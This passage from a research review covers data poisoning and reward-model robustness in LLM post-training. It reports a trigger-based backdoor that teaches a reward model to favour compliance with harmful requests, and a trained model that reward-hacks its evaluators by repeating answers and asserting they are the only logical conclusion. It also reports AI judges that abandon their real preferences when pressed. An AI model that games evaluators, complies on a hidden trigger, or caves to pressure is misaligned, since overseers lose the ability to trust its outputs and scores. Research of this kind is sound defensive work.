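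*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses poisoned examples to train a reward model to give higher scores to answers that comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contains a certain trigger. It then reuses those examples to train a language model against that reward model. Because the experiment has only one reward model, it can't show whether honest ones would have outvoted it.

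In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied a less targeted kind of corruption inside a single reward model. Wu took a dataset of human choices between pairs of responses, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 0% to 50% of the pairs, chosen at random, and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. Swapping about 16% of the pairs halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. Halving the larger model's gap took about 33%.

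The models' accuracy at picking the preferred response fell much more slowly, by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped. A short calculation shows why. If a share p of annotators prefers a response, random swaps at rate r change that share to

r + p(1 − 2r),

which stays above one half as long as p was above one half and r is below it. The better response therefore keeps its lead, but the lead shrinks. Reward models learn the logarithm of the odds that one response beats another. For a pair on which 80% of annotators agree, this halves when about 22% of the labels are swapped, which is between Wu's two figures.

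Wu also used reward models trained with different shares of swapped labels to choose among responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each corrupted reward model picked the one it scored highest from up to 64 of them. A reward model trained on unaltered labels then scored the picks. With half the labels swapped, choosing from more responses brought essentially no improvement over picking at random, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising. This is expected, since labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which response is better. The corrupted model had instead learned to give longer responses higher scores.

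These percentages aren't capture thresholds, because random swaps make a reward model less informative without steering it toward a target. An adversary who chose which labels to change might need to change far fewer. The choice of labels mattered even without a target. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps reversed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed 23%.

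Asking annotators to check their choices may not reveal the problem. Wu showed 50 people a response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. They missed 91% of the swaps. AI judges noticed swaps more reliably when their earlier reasoning was still in view, but many gave up their real preference when pressed to. The 13 models with a clean test gave in at a median rate of 91%.

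### Reward models that are merely imperfect

Earlier experiments combined honest but imperfect reward models. In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles, using the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Afrin and Shihab summarize earlier work of this kind as showing that cautious rules can greatly reduce overoptimization, particularly when the training labels are noisy. Overoptimization means raising the measured score so far that true quality falls. Eisenstein and colleagues were more guarded that same year, writing in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the task well.

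Reward models in an ensemble can give different scores even when the models are nearly identical. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data. All ten used the same frozen language model and differed only in a final layer of 2,048 numbers. Their scores for the same response still had a variance of between 3 and 14, or a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 4 points. The difference in score between two responses also varied from model to model, so the models didn't differ only in where their scales started.

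Banerjee and colleagues then trained a small language model, GPT-2, against the average of the ten scores. They did this 80 times and judged the results with a larger reward model. In 29% of the runs, the trained model was worse than the original. In another 80 runs, they penalized the model more for changing its behavior where the reward models disagreed. The share of failures fell to 5%, while the average result did not change significantly.

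This test measures only errors that disagreement can reveal. Ten final layers on one frozen model probably share many mistakes, and the penalty does nothing about those. A corrupted source could also cause a good response to be penalized by disagreeing sharply about it, as with a variance penalty on scores.

Another approach is to make each reward model harder to fool. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) adds adversarial examples to a reward model's training data and compares the result with using an ensemble's mean score, or that mean minus the ensemble's uncertainty. The extra examples mostly made training more robust to reward hacking, and only slightly improved the trained AI's best performance.

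### When training continues for longer

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on grade-school math problems without telling it the answers. The reward depended on the probability an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the model served as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching the result of training with known answers.

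When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write solutions that got high scores from the evaluator without solving the problem. These solutions repeated the final answer many times or called it the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then used four evaluators, none of them deliberately corrupted. Three were fixed models from different developers, and the fourth was the model being trained. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had found styles of argument that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

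Rentschler and Roberts averaged the logarithms of the four evaluators' probabilities, which, like the weighted product, gives every evaluator a soft veto. If three evaluators gave a solution a 100% chance of being correct and the fourth gave it 1%, it would get the same reward as a solution to which all four gave 32%. An ordinary average of the first solution's probabilities would be about 75%. To earn a high reward, the model had to score reasonably well with all four evaluators, and it apparently learned to do so with wrong answers, without an adversary corrupting any evaluator.

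One would expect this failure when evaluators share errors, as Kohli's nine judges did. The experiment doesn't show how well taking the median or the lowest score would have worked, but neither rule can reject a wrong answer that every evaluator rates highly.

A small amount of trusted information helped much more than the extra evaluators. In another test with the model as its own evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answers to some problems in the evaluator's instructions. On those problems, persuasive wording was less likely to earn a reward for a wrong answer, and the model being trained wasn't told which problems they were. Accuracy stayed stable through the longer training when the evaluator had answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%. Math answers are easy to check, though. For open-ended plans, the designer would need reliable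 reviewers to judge even that 1%.
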